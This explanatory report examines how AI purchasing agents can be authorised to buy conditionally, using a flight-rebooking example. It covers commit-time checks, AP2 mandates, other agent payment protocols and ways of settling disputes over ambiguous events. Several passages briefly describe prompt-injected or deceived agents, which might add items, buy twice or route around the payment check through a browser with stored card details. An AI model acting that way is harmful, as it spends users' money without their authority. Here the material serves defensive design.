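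The enforcement point can compare two numbers quickly, without information about why the authority changed. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the change affects a particular order, so a small order that fits within both the old and new limits still has to be authorised again. The same would happen if the limit had risen, since any change in authority raises the epoch.

Some changes affect a single action but not the agent's general authority. Shajari describes an agent that may place orders of up to $10,000 and has compliance clearance for an $8,000 order. If the compliance team withdraws the clearance, the limit stays at $10,000 and the epoch doesn't change. He proposes a second number, the authorisation-basis version, for such cases. Reinstating flight 417 could be one of them, because the agent might keep its general permission to buy tickets but lose the justification for this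 purchase.

The prototype does not include the second number. Shajari tested the rest in one simulated trading domain, where a local gateway rejected stale orders before they reached a simulated broker. He did not test whether the check would hold if the authority changed between the comparison and the order's arrival at a real broker. The results also don't show how well the method would work for travel.

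### Permits with a deadline

An older permit can be less dangerous if the system reserves money for it and limits how long it lasts. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines an exchange between the decision point and the enforcement point that does both. The enforcement point first sends a "decide" request with the exact action and its values. If the decision point permits the action, it reserves the money and records its decision before replying. The enforcement point then acts and must send exactly one report of the outcome.

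The decision point reserves the money in an atomic step, so two simultaneous requests for $640 can't both pass under a $900 budget. A permit can carry an `execute_within` deadline. If no report arrives by then, the permit is void and the decision point releases the money. Without the deadline, an agent could keep the whole budget reserved by requesting permits and never acting on them.

Saha accepts that the deadline only limits the time between permission and action. If the decision point issued a five-minute permit at 16:28, the enforcement point could still pay at 16:31, after the airline had reinstated the flight. The draft is stricter about actions that wait for human approval. The decision point evaluates the request again after the person approves it, so a general stop order issued during the wait still prevents the action.

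### What a check at the commit point can miss

A check at the commit point covers only the facts listed in the policy. Suppose the airline cancels flight 417 and moves the traveller to its evening flight for free. If the policy lists only the cancellation, the traveller's permission and the price, every check passes and the agent buys a $640 seat that the traveller no longer needs. Adding facts to the policy reduces such mistakes but makes the system more likely to refuse legitimate purchases.

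The check also cannot stop actions that bypass it. If the agent can use a browser that stores the traveller's card details, it can buy a seat on a carrier's website without contacting the protected payment service. Saha excludes this case from the protocol's guarantees, along with cases where an enforcement point requests permission for one action and performs another. The remedy is to remove the unprotected route, as Replit did when it separated development databases from live ones.

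Santos-Grueiro's guarantees depend on honest sources, so a false cancellation notice would still let the purchase through. A source can also cause a less obvious error by reusing an identifier, which may make claims from two different approvals appear to belong to the same one.

Saha's draft requires each deployment to have a preset rule for what an enforcement point does when an outage cuts it off from the decision point. This rule trades off safety against usefulness. The recommended setting is to fail closed, which blocks the action. A second setting allows a stored list of simple actions but excludes anything that needs a budget or an approval, so the agent couldn't buy a ticket. A third lets actions proceed, but the draft forbids making it the default.

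An outage in the middle of a payment is harder to handle. If the payment service sends the $640 charge and crashes before it receives the result, nobody knows whether the traveller has a ticket. Saha forbids the enforcement point to try again unless it can establish that the first attempt failed. Until then, it must report the outcome as "timeout". If the seller accepts an idempotency key, a code that identifies repeated requests as the same one, a second attempt can't produce a second ticket.

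Some effects cannot be reversed. If the agent sends the traveller's passport number to a ticket seller and the payment service then refuses the purchase, the seller still has the number. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover such disclosures unless a separate check controls whether the data is sent.

Saha's draft states in its abstract that a system must never execute an irreversible action without a human. The detailed rule is narrower. It mentions only the tier of automatic actions without a spending cap, so it is unclear whether the capped tier is covered too. Saha also warns against treating an action as reversible when undoing it depends on someone the system does not control, and a refund for the $640 seat would depend on the airline or seller. If the abstract's rule applied to every tier, the agent could not buy the seat while the traveller slept, even if the cancellation was genuine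 and every check had passed.

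## How do payment protocols handle purchases that wait for a condition?

Neither the company that sells the traveller a replacement ticket nor the bank that issued the traveller's card heard the instruction about flight 417. Payment protocols for agents give both a signed record of what the principal authorised, so that they can check an order against it. The design examined most closely here can make a purchase wait for a low price or for tickets to go on sale, but it has no built-in way to wait for an airline to cancel a flight.

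That design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026 and apparently the latest published text, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that the company is handing AP2 to an industry association so that the protocol stays independent of any one platform. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 further, together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework.

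### Who does what in AP2

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Task | In the flight 417 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, assembles the order and carries out the purchase | The booking agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains their consent | A confirmation screen in the traveller's app |
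| Credential provider | Releases payment details to an authorised agent | The traveller's digital wallet |
| Merchant | Offers the order and checks that the agent may buy these items | The ticket seller |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment belongs to this order and processes it | The seller's card processor |

One company can play several roles, so the maker of a booking app could supply the agent, the confirmation screen and the wallet. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every role has to run its checks in deterministic code. These rules are strict because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so designers have to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

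The seller and the wallet are each both a decision point and an enforcement point. Each evaluates some of the traveller's constraints, and the seller can withhold the ticket while the wallet can withhold the payment details. None of the protocol's five roles is an attester, so nobody is responsible for stating that the airline cancelled the flight.

### From signed constraints to a receipt

AP2 splits the permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and the wallet checks it, sometimes together with the card network. Both are open when the traveller signs them, and the agent closes them once it has found a particular seat:

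1. On Wednesday, the agent drafts two open mandates. The trusted surface displays them, confirms the traveller's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
2. On Friday, the agent finds a $640 seat. The seller signs a checkout, which is an exact description of the order, and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the seller's checkout and a hash of the open mandate behind it.
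4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the payment constraints, then returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the seller. The seller checks that the hash matches its latest checkout, evaluates the checkout constraints and starts the payment.
6. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout and processes it. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the seller signs one for the order.

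The hashes prevent the agent from using the approval for the $640 seat to pay for a different order. They also limit what each party learns. The wallet receives only a hash of the order, and the agent may show the seller only the constraints the seller needs.

AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task. In its example, they last an hour, and the agent closes them within 20 seconds. The traveller's mandates would have to last from Wednesday until Friday evening, which would give an attacker far longer to mislead the agent. According to the documentation, some mandates will be long-lived, and makers of shopping agents should let users see and manage the active ones.

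### What the constraints test

Version 0.2 defines two constraints on the checkout and eight on the payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out those on the payment.

| Constraint | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Checkout: allowed merchants | The seller is among the merchants that the agent has revealed from the user's list |
| Checkout: line items | The order contains the required quantities of acceptable items and nothing else |
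| Payment: amount range | The amount lies between the minimum and the maximum, in the stated currency |
| Payment: allowed payees | The payee is on the user's list |
| Payment: allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the user's list |
| Payment: allowed initiation providers | The company that starts the payment, if there is one, is on the user's list |
| Payment: execution date | The payment's date falls within the stated window |
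| Payment: reference | The order's checkout mandate derives from the open checkout mandate named here |
| Payment: agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the limit |
| Payment: budget | This amount plus all earlier amounts under the mandate is at most the maximum |

Most of these are simple comparisons. The line-items constraint takes more work, because one item might satisfy several requirements and the verifier may count it only once. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem. A program links each requirement to the items that could satisfy it and finds F, the largest number of items that it can assign without using any item or requirement twice. The constraint holds only if

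F = total quantity required = total quantity in the order.

In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks:

| Order | F | Required | In the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Accept |
| Red shoes | 1 | 2 | 1 | Refuse |
| Red shoes and blue shoes | 1 | 2 | 2 | Refuse |
| Red shoes, blue shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |

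This rule would stop a deceived agent from adding travel insurance to the traveller's order as a separate item. But the traveller can't easily use it, because they have to list acceptable items by identifier, and on Wednesday nobody knows which seats will be for sale on Friday. If the traveller leaves the constraint out, the mandate no longer requires the agent to buy a flight and would allow it to buy $900 worth of shoes instead.

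AP2's recurrence rule doesn't clearly limit an agent to a single purchase. The rule is satisfied if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", but AP2 doesn't specify whether the current occurrences include the purchase under review. If the maximum is 1, a verifier that counts only earlier purchases would allow a second ticket, because the one earlier purchase doesn't exceed the maximum.

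The rule for the execution date has a similar gap. A payment mandate without a date means immediate payment, and the rule doesn't define what the verifier should then compare with the window. The current time is the obvious choice, but programmers have to infer that.

### Shoes, concert tickets and flight 417

One of AP2's examples is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The open checkout mandate would name the shoes, and the open payment mandate would set a maximum of 9999 cents, because a maximum of 10000 would also allow exactly $100. The agent watches the price and asks for a checkout when it drops below $100. If the agent misreads the price and orders too early, the wallet rejects the payment.

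The constraint doesn't test whether the price has dropped, so if the shoes already cost $95 when the user signs, the agent can buy them at once. It also applies to the whole payment. If delivery costs $8, the total for $95 shoes is $103, which exceeds the limit, although the user would probably consider the condition met.

The other example is to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. AP2 needs no constraint for availability, because the agent can't close the mandates until the seller has signed a checkout for the tickets. The seller decides when sales open, so a signed checkout is good evidence that the tickets are available. "Close to the main stage" is harder to express as a constraint. If the seller has published identifiers for the nearest seats, the user can list them as acceptable items. Otherwise the agent has to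 judge what counts as close, and no verifier checks its judgement.

AP2 can treat a price or an offer that the user is waiting for as a transaction condition, because both are visible in the proposed transaction. The cancellation of flight 417 is an external condition. If the agent ordered the $640 seat at 14:00 on Friday, while flight 417 was still on schedule, the amount would be within the limit, the card would be correct, and the signatures and hashes would match. The wallet and the seller would both accept the order, because all ten constraints concern the order, its payment or earlier uses of the mandate. The execution date can delay a payment until a set time, but not until an event occurs.

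A booking app could still check the cancellation before sending the order. AP2 suggests that deterministic code, not the language model, should examine each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. That code could look up flight 417 in the airline's status service and withhold the signature if the flight is still on schedule. This would stop a deceived model from placing the order, but neither the wallet nor the seller could verify that the check had taken place.

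### A new constraint for cancelled flights

AP2 lets anyone define a new type of constraint. The definition needs a unique name, a schema that marks which fields the agent can keep from a verifier, and an algorithm for evaluating it. A constraint for the traveller might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "com.example.flight_cancelled",
  "flight": "XX417",
  "departure_date": "2026-10-09",
  "cancelled_before": "2026-10-09T18:00:00-04:00",
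  "attester": "status.example.com",
  "max_report_age_seconds": 900
}
```

The verifier would evaluate it in three steps:

1. Obtain the attester's signed status report for this flight and date, and check the signature.
2. Accept if the report is at most 15 minutes old, shows the flight as cancelled and gives a cancellation time before 18:00.
3. If there is no usable report, treat the constraint as unresolved.

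The definition must also specify how the report reaches the verifier. Under AP2's general rule, the verifier evaluates constraints against the closed mandate, which the agent writes. The agent could copy the signed report into that mandate but leave out a later reinstatement. The wallet could avoid this by asking the attester directly, but this would add an outside request in the middle of a payment.

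The constraint belongs in the payment mandate because the seller evaluates checkout constraints and has more to gain from a sale than the wallet does. The wallet would have to see the flight number and date, so the schema couldn't let the agent hide them.

### When a verifier can't evaluate a constraint

A verifier that meets an unknown constraint must treat it as failed. The new constraint would therefore work only with wallets whose makers had implemented it, and any other wallet would fail closed. AP2 defines four errors for a refusal:

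| Error | Cause | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate fails verification, for instance because a signature is wrong | The attempt ends |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate does not approve the requested action | The attempt ends |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The constraint is unknown, or the verifier can't confirm that the order meets it | The user can approve the exact order |
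| `mandates_not_supported` | The verifier doesn't accept mandates for this action | The user can buy in the ordinary way |

After an `unresolved_constraint` error, the seller or wallet can bring the user back to approve the closed mandates in person, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes. This protects the traveller's money, but the traveller loses the benefit of authorising the purchase in advance. The seller can also ask for confirmation when the instruction doesn't name a specific product, as with "any carrier".

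`invalid_mandate` and `unresolved_constraint` overlap. If the agent orders a $1,040 seat, one wallet might return `invalid_mandate` because the mandate doesn't approve the order, and end the attempt. Another might return `unresolved_constraint` because it can't confirm that the order meets the constraints, and ask the traveller, who may well prefer to pay the extra $140.

Many sellers may not accept mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a broader protocol for online shopping, activates AP2 only if both the seller and the platform placing the order declare support for it (*AP2 Mandates*, 2026). An instruction to rebook on "any carrier" would then cover only carriers whose systems accept these mandates.

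### Using one mandate twice

An open mandate can fit many orders, so a deceived agent could buy a $640 seat from one carrier and a $700 seat from another. AP2 forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. The agent can therefore try the second carrier only if the first rejects the order, for example because the seat has gone.

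The rule binds the shopping agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. The documentation addresses this by having deterministic code control the agent's key and by protecting receipts from the language model. Wallets, card networks and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A cautious traveller could add a recurrence limit and a $900 budget to the payment mandate. The wallet would then have to keep a running total, and would refuse the $700 seat because $640 + $700 exceeds $900.

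Read literally, the rule would block some legitimate purchases by honest agents. An agent that buys something every month under a recurrence constraint gets a success receipt for the first purchase, not a rejection, so the rule would forbid the second. Similarly, if a carrier's system crashes before it sends a receipt, the agent has no rejection and may not try another carrier, even though the traveller has no ticket.

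### Dollars or cents

AP2's payment specification contradicts itself on the units for the amount range. Its schema requires whole numbers of the currency's minor unit, so $900 is written as 90000. The example beside the schema sets a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars, and it was still uncorrected in late August 2026. A longer example in the same document follows the schema, with a limit of 20000 ($200) for a payment of $199.

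The payment itself states its amount in cents, so two verifiers that read the limit differently can reach opposite decisions about the same seat:

| Maximum in the mandate | Verifier that reads cents | Verifier that reads dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 90000, following the schema | Limit of $900: accepts $640, refuses $1,040 | Limit of $90,000: accepts both |
| 900.00, following the example | Limit of $9: refuses both | Limit of $900: accepts $640, refuses $1,040 |

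A strict check against the schema would reject 100.50 because it isn't a whole number, but it might let 900.00 through because many validators accept a number as an integer if its fractional part is zero. The wallet and the card network may both have to check the same payment mandate, so they could get different results for a single purchase.

docs.rs' *adk-payments 1.0.0* documents a third-party library that stores an AP2 amount as a decimal number and splits it at the decimal point to work out the smaller unit. The library may follow an earlier version of the protocol, but two companies on different versions could still run into this mismatch. The budget constraint is even less clear, because its schema doesn't give a unit and its example sets a maximum of 1000.00.

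### What the dispute checks establish

If the traveller disputes the purchase, somebody can bring the mandates and receipts together and verify them. AP2 prescribes five checks:

1. Repeat the seller's checks on the checkout mandate, including its constraints.
2. Recompute the hash of the seller's signed checkout.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this closed checkout mandate.
4. Repeat the processor's check that the payment belongs to this checkout.
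5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this closed payment mandate.

If all five succeed, the parties can use the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". More exactly, they can show that somebody with an accepted key signed the checkout constraints, that this order was signed with the agent's key, and that the order met those constraints. They can also show which results the seller and the processor reported for it. Under one of AP2's two trust models, the accepted key belongs to the company that provides the agent, not to the user, so the evidence that the traveller consented is only as reliable as that company's confirmation screen and its protection of the key.

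The five checks don't clearly cover the $900 limit. The limit is in the open payment mandate, but the fourth check refers to the processor's rule, which requires only that the payment match the order. Someone who followed the list literally could confirm a $1,040 purchase without comparing it with the limit. They could catch the excess by also repeating the wallet's checks, if the wallet or the agent supplies the open payment mandate.

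None of the five checks concerns flight 417, so even if all of them succeeded, they would not resolve an objection from the traveller that the airline never cancelled it. A custom constraint would help only if somebody had also kept the attester's signed report.

The AP2 specification doesn't cover how an adjudicator should use the evidence, how long the parties must keep it or how they retrieve it. To see the order, a wallet has to get the checkout mandate from the agent or the seller, and AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request it. The parties also have to store the mandates in their original encoded form, because the same data with different spacing gives a different hash. AP2's FAQ suggests that a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of a dispute to help decide who is accountable. Who bears the loss still depends on payment law and the networks'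 own rules, because AP2 doesn't allocate it.

### Other records of an agent's authority

Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent works alongside AP2. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, it creates a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user has authorised. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how systems represent that consent and verify it as evidence. The log could help to show that the traveller authorised a purchase of up to $900 and that the agent stayed within the limit. Proving the airline's cancellation would still require an attester, because the cancellation is neither an act of consent nor an action of the agent.

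OpenAI and Stripe took a narrower approach in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The protocol's *Changelog* (2025) dates the first Delegate Payment specification to 29 September 2025. The platform that runs the agent asks a payment company, such as Stripe, for a token with an allowance. In that first version, an allowance covers a single payment and states a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. The payment company enforces these limits when the merchant charges the token.

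An allowance names a checkout session, so the platform can't obtain one on Wednesday for a seat it won't find until Friday. It would have to store the traveller's instruction and request the allowance after the cancellation. The payment company would see an ordinary payment with a $900 limit and no sign that it depended on a cancelled flight. But an attacker would have no long-lived payment permission to misuse before Friday.

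Visa combines technical controls with duties for the companies that run agents. It released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti note in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (2026). A legal commentary on Mondaq summarises what Visa requires of a company that lets users buy through agents:

- register with the network;
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
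- enforce transaction controls that reflect the scope of what the user delegated;
- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

Visa offers software interfaces that let a platform set, update or cancel a user's instruction, retrieve payment credentials for a purchase and report the outcome. In a European programme, Visa linked each purchase to a verified user and an explicit instruction using passkeys, which let people confirm their identity with a device instead of a password. If the traveller's meeting moved online on Friday afternoon, the platform could cancel the stored instruction before the agent retrieved a credential.

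The duty to apply controls that match the delegation arguably covers the cancellation, since the traveller delegated the purchase only if the airline cancelled. The platform would then have to check for itself whether flight 417 was cancelled, and it would be wise to keep the airline's notice with the other records. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the network checks independently, because Visa's published rules for its client financial institutions omit certain details about network security.

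| System | Limits or instructions it carries | Who checks them | Where a check of the cancellation could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Ten defined constraints, plus custom ones | The seller, the wallet and sometimes the card network | A custom constraint, or code that guards the agent's key |
| Verifiable Intent | A record of what the user authorised and the agent did | Whoever examines the record, for instance in a dispute | A separate signed notice kept with the record |
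| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry | The payment company that issued the token | The platform, before it requests the token |
| Visa | The user's approved instruction and matching controls | The agent's platform, with further controls in the network | The platform, before it retrieves a credential |

The FIDO Alliance could define a shared constraint for outside events. Its working group on agent payments is chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa and is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Members from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health chair a parallel group on how users delegate actions to agents. Every company behind the four systems except Stripe therefore holds a leading position in these groups, so a common format for a cancellation notice wouldn't need a new forum.

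## How can a dispute over an ambiguous event be decided?

Flight 417 is due to leave at 20:00 on Friday. At 16:10 the airline announces that it will leave at 10:00 on Saturday instead, fourteen hours late, under the same number. The traveller and the booking platform agree on these facts but can still disagree about whether the airline has "cancelled" the flight. If the agent buys a $640 seat, the traveller can object that the airline only delayed the flight. If it buys nothing, the traveller can object that moving a Friday flight to Saturday amounts to cancelling it. Somebody has to decide what "cancelled" means, because more evidence wouldn't settle the dispute.

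The Court of Justice of the European Union faced almost the same question in *Sturgeon v Condor*. In July 2005 the Sturgeon family were due to fly from Toronto to Frankfurt. The departure board listed their flight as cancelled, and the airline returned the passengers' luggage and sent them to a hotel. They flew the next day under the original flight number and arrived about 25 hours late. The court ruled in November 2009 that a late flight is delayed, not cancelled, if it otherwise goes ahead as the airline originally planned, however long the delay. Neither the departure board nor the staff's announcements settled the matter. The court also gave passengers who arrive at least three hours late the same right to compensation as passengers on cancelled flights.

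On that reading, the airline has not cancelled flight 417. But the court was interpreting an EU regulation on compensation, which the traveller probably didn't have in mind on Wednesday, and it ruled more than four years after the flight in that case.

### What the parties can disagree about

| Dispute | How it could arise over flight 417 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague predicate | The airline delays the flight by fourteen hours, and the rule doesn't define "cancels" | A definition, or somebody with authority to supply one |
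| Conflicting sources | The airline's app lists a delay, but the airport's board lists a cancellation | An order of priority among sources |
| Source later revised | A status service reports a cancellation at 16:12 and changes it to a delay at 16:40, after the agent has bought a seat | A rule on which version counts |
| Disputed time | The airline decides to cancel at 17:50 and announces it at 18:10 | A choice of which time the deadline applies to |
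| Event that fits the words but not the purpose | The airline cancels flight 417 and carries the same passengers at the same hour as flight 1417 | Somebody who may look beyond the wording |
| Failure to act | The agent treats the delay as no cancellation and buys nothing | Proof that the trigger occurred and that the agent could have bought a suitable seat in time |

A condition that defines the event, source, deadline and rule for revisions prevents most disputes of the first four types. The other two can still arise after careful drafting, because no one can list every airline scheduling practice in advance.

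A failure to act is hard to prove because there is no purchase to examine. The traveller has to show that a seat under $900 was on sale after the trigger occurred, and the seller may no longer have a record of it. The claim would be much easier to check if the agent logged the offers it saw and rejected.

### A person named in advance

The principal can avoid much of this by choosing one person to decide. American law offers an example in the springing power of attorney, a document that gives a human agent authority over somebody's affairs only once a stated event occurs, usually the principal's incapacity. Section 109 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute from 2006 that many US states have adopted, lets the principal authorise one or more people to determine in writing that the event has occurred. If the event is incapacity and the principal named nobody, or the named person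 can't or won't decide, a physician can determine that the principal is mentally incapable, and a lawyer, judge or suitable official can determine that the principal is missing, detained or unable to return from abroad.

A bank that receives a springing power of attorney still needs to know whether the triggering event has happened. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act allows the bank to rely on a certificate that the agent signs under penalty of perjury, and the Act's sample form includes a statement that the event has occurred. This lets agents attest to their own triggers, but the criminal penalty for lying applies only to human agents, not to software. Florida has refused to recognise most new springing powers since October 2011.

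The 2014 sale of the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team depended on a similar clause. The team belonged to a family trust, and a trustee lost office if two qualified doctors certified in writing that he was incapacitated. In May, two doctors certified that Donald Sterling was incapacitated. His wife Shelly became sole trustee and agreed to sell the team to Steve Ballmer for $2 billion. Donald Sterling contested the certificates, but in July a Los Angeles judge upheld them and allowed the sale to close without waiting for an appeal. By the time the appeal court agreed in November 2015, Ballmer had owned the team for fifteen months, so a ruling the other way could hardly have undone the sale.

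The traveller could name a colleague who knows about the Saturday meeting. The colleague would see that a fourteen-hour delay defeats the purpose of the trip, and could answer within minutes for free. But the colleague might be asleep too, and the platform may not accept the traveller's colleague as neutral if it later has to defend a purchase.

### Documents alone

Banks that issue letters of credit judge documents instead of events. In a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as a carrier's receipt for the goods. Most banks follow UCP 600, a set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce, which gives the bank up to five banking days to decide from the documents alone whether they appear to meet the terms. If the bank refuses to pay, it must list every discrepancy in a single notice. If it misses the deadline, it loses the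 right to object.

Under UCP 600, the bank also disregards a condition if the credit names no document to prove it. If a credit required payment "if the airline cancels flight 417" and named no such document, the bank would therefore pay whether or not the flight departed. Under AP2, by contrast, a constraint fails if the verifier doesn't recognise it, which is safer for the traveller's money.

In *Rayner v Hambro's Bank* (1942), the English Court of Appeal held that a bank was right to refuse payment because a document described the goods in different words from the credit. The credit covered "Coromandel groundnuts", but the carrier's receipt described "machine-shelled groundnut kernels". People in the trade knew that these were the same thing, but the court held that a banker can't be expected to know the customs of every trade. A payment service that required the status "CANCELLED" would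 likewise refuse a notice marked "WITHDRAWN".

The method fails if the documents are false. In *Sztejn v Schroder*, a New York case from 1941, a buyer alleged that the seller had shipped crates of cow hair and rubbish with papers that described bristles. The court held that the bank shouldn't pay if the seller had committed this fraud. Otherwise, banks pay first, and the buyer has to sue the seller separately.

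Under a document rule, the fourteen-hour delay leads to a quick and predictable refusal, because the airline's notice reads "DELAYED". The meeting doesn't affect that result, and AP2's signed mandates wouldn't change it, because they record what the traveller authorised and not what the airline did.

### A standing panel of experts

A credit default swap pays its buyer if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a missed payment or a forced restructuring of its debt. Traders need one answer on whether an event has occurred that applies to thousands of contracts. Since 2009, regional determinations committees of banks and investment firms have made that decision. In the original design, a committee had fifteen voting members and needed twelve votes to settle most questions about credit events. If fewer than twelve agreed, the question went to three outside reviewers.

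Greece's debt restructuring in 2012 tested the system. On 1 March the committee for Europe unanimously decided that no credit event had occurred. Greece had already agreed terms with many of its private lenders, and many observers thought it had plainly defaulted, but the definition required a deal that also bound the lenders who had refused. On 9 March Greece used legal clauses to force the deal on those lenders, and within hours the committee unanimously decided that a credit event had occurred. An auction on 19 March set the price for settling the contracts.

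A committee that keeps to the definition can also reward a party that contrives the event. In 2018 the American homebuilder Hovnanian skipped an interest payment that it could easily have made on bonds held by its own subsidiary. A fund that had bought swaps on Hovnanian's debt had offered it cheap finance in return for missing the payment, which would have made the swaps pay out. The parties settled before that happened, and in 2019 the swaps industry's trade association changed the definition so that a missed payment counts only if it is connected with a worsening of the borrower's finances. An airline that cancels a half-empty flight to sell seats on a later one would raise the same problem.

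The committees' members have expertise, but they also trade the contracts that their votes affect, so they may have a stake in the answer. No panel would meet over one $640 ticket, but the travel industry could set one up to rule once on whether a long delay under the same flight number counts as a cancellation. Booking platforms could then apply that ruling to every permission that uses the word.

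### An answer that stands unless somebody challenges it

UMA, a blockchain project, reserves its expensive procedure, a vote by token holders, for contested cases. Its largest user is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs. Under Polymarket's current rules, anyone may propose the answer to a question by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the answer within two hours, it stands. A challenger posts an equal bond, and the first challenge starts a new round with a new proposal. If somebody challenges that proposal too, UMA's token holders vote, with votes weighted by holdings. A disputed question takes four to six days in total.

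Few proposed answers are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1%. Many disputes are only about timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. An agent would make the same mistake if it reported at 17:00 on Friday that flight 417 had escaped cancellation while it could still be cancelled.

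The best-known dispute of 2025 was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. Traders had bet on whether he would wear one before July, and he attended a NATO summit in June in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Outlets including the BBC and Reuters had called the outfit a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. But in three votes by UMA token holders, "yes" never received more than 7.26%, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market closed on "no" on 8 July, after $242 million in trading. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that the voters had a precedent, because UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

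Such lopsided votes are weak evidence of independent agreement, because UMA counts tokens rather than people and fines those who vote with the minority. The fine is meant to push voters towards the correct answer, but in an ambiguous case it pushes them towards the answer they expect others to give. A voter who thought the outfit was a suit could therefore lose money by voting that way.

A prediction market on peace with Iran may have had more money at stake than any other market with a wording dispute in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported in June that traders were arguing over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace deal. A smaller dispute, about a sale of bitcoin, matters more for agents because it was about timing. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any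 by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* describes the dispute as a conflict between the time of the event and the time of its confirmation. Polymarket published a note saying that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* objects that the question referred to when the sale occurred, not when the company announced it. The ruling was "no", and Liu and colleagues cite a July report that traders had sued Polymarket over it.

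For such cases, Nechepurenko records separate times for the event, the first sufficient evidence, the moment when the rules permit an answer, and the proposal. This would have exposed the gap in the question, which had only one deadline. Strategy's sale came before that deadline and the evidence came after it. The flight 417 rule avoids this problem if it sets separate deadlines for the cancellation and for the report of it.

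Polymarket's note also shows that anyone allowed to clarify a rule has some of the resolver's power. Polymarket's rules say that a clarification must not change a question's basic intent, but voters are supposed to take it into account. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, which is less troubling than a clarification during a dispute. If a booking platform could define "cancelled" on Friday afternoon, it would be deciding a dispute to which it was a party.

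### When a challenge is worth the money

A bond discourages careless challenges, but also some good ones. According to Polymarket's documentation, a proposer who wins a dispute receives half of the challenger's bond, or $375. 0xkowloon, in *Market Resolution*, explains that a winning challenger also gets only half of the loser's bond, and that UMA keeps the rest. If the winner got the whole bond, a dishonest proposer about to be caught could challenge their own proposal from another account and get all of the money back.

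Suppose a challenger with no other interest in the question has a probability p of winning. The expected gain is

375p − 750(1 − p),

which is positive only if p > 750/1,125, or two thirds. The challenger should therefore leave an answer alone if they think it is 60% likely to be wrong. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process* gives a reward of $250 instead of $375, which would raise the threshold to 75%. Time spent on gathering evidence raises it further. With a $375 reward and $30 worth of effort, the threshold is about 69%.

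It falls if the challenger has money riding on the answer. If winning also saves them an amount G, a challenge pays when

p > 750 / (1,125 + G).

A traveller trying to recover $640 for a ticket would need $750 in cash to challenge an answer, and should do so only if the chance of winning is above 42%. A trader with $5,000 at stake needs only a 12% chance. People with large positions therefore have reason to challenge even sound answers, and outsiders have reason to let doubtful ones stand.

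A smaller bond would help the traveller. If the bond were $100 and the reward $50, the threshold would fall to about 13%, because 100/(150 + 640) ≈ 0.13. The threshold would fall for everybody else too, so the platform would have to deal with many more weak complaints.

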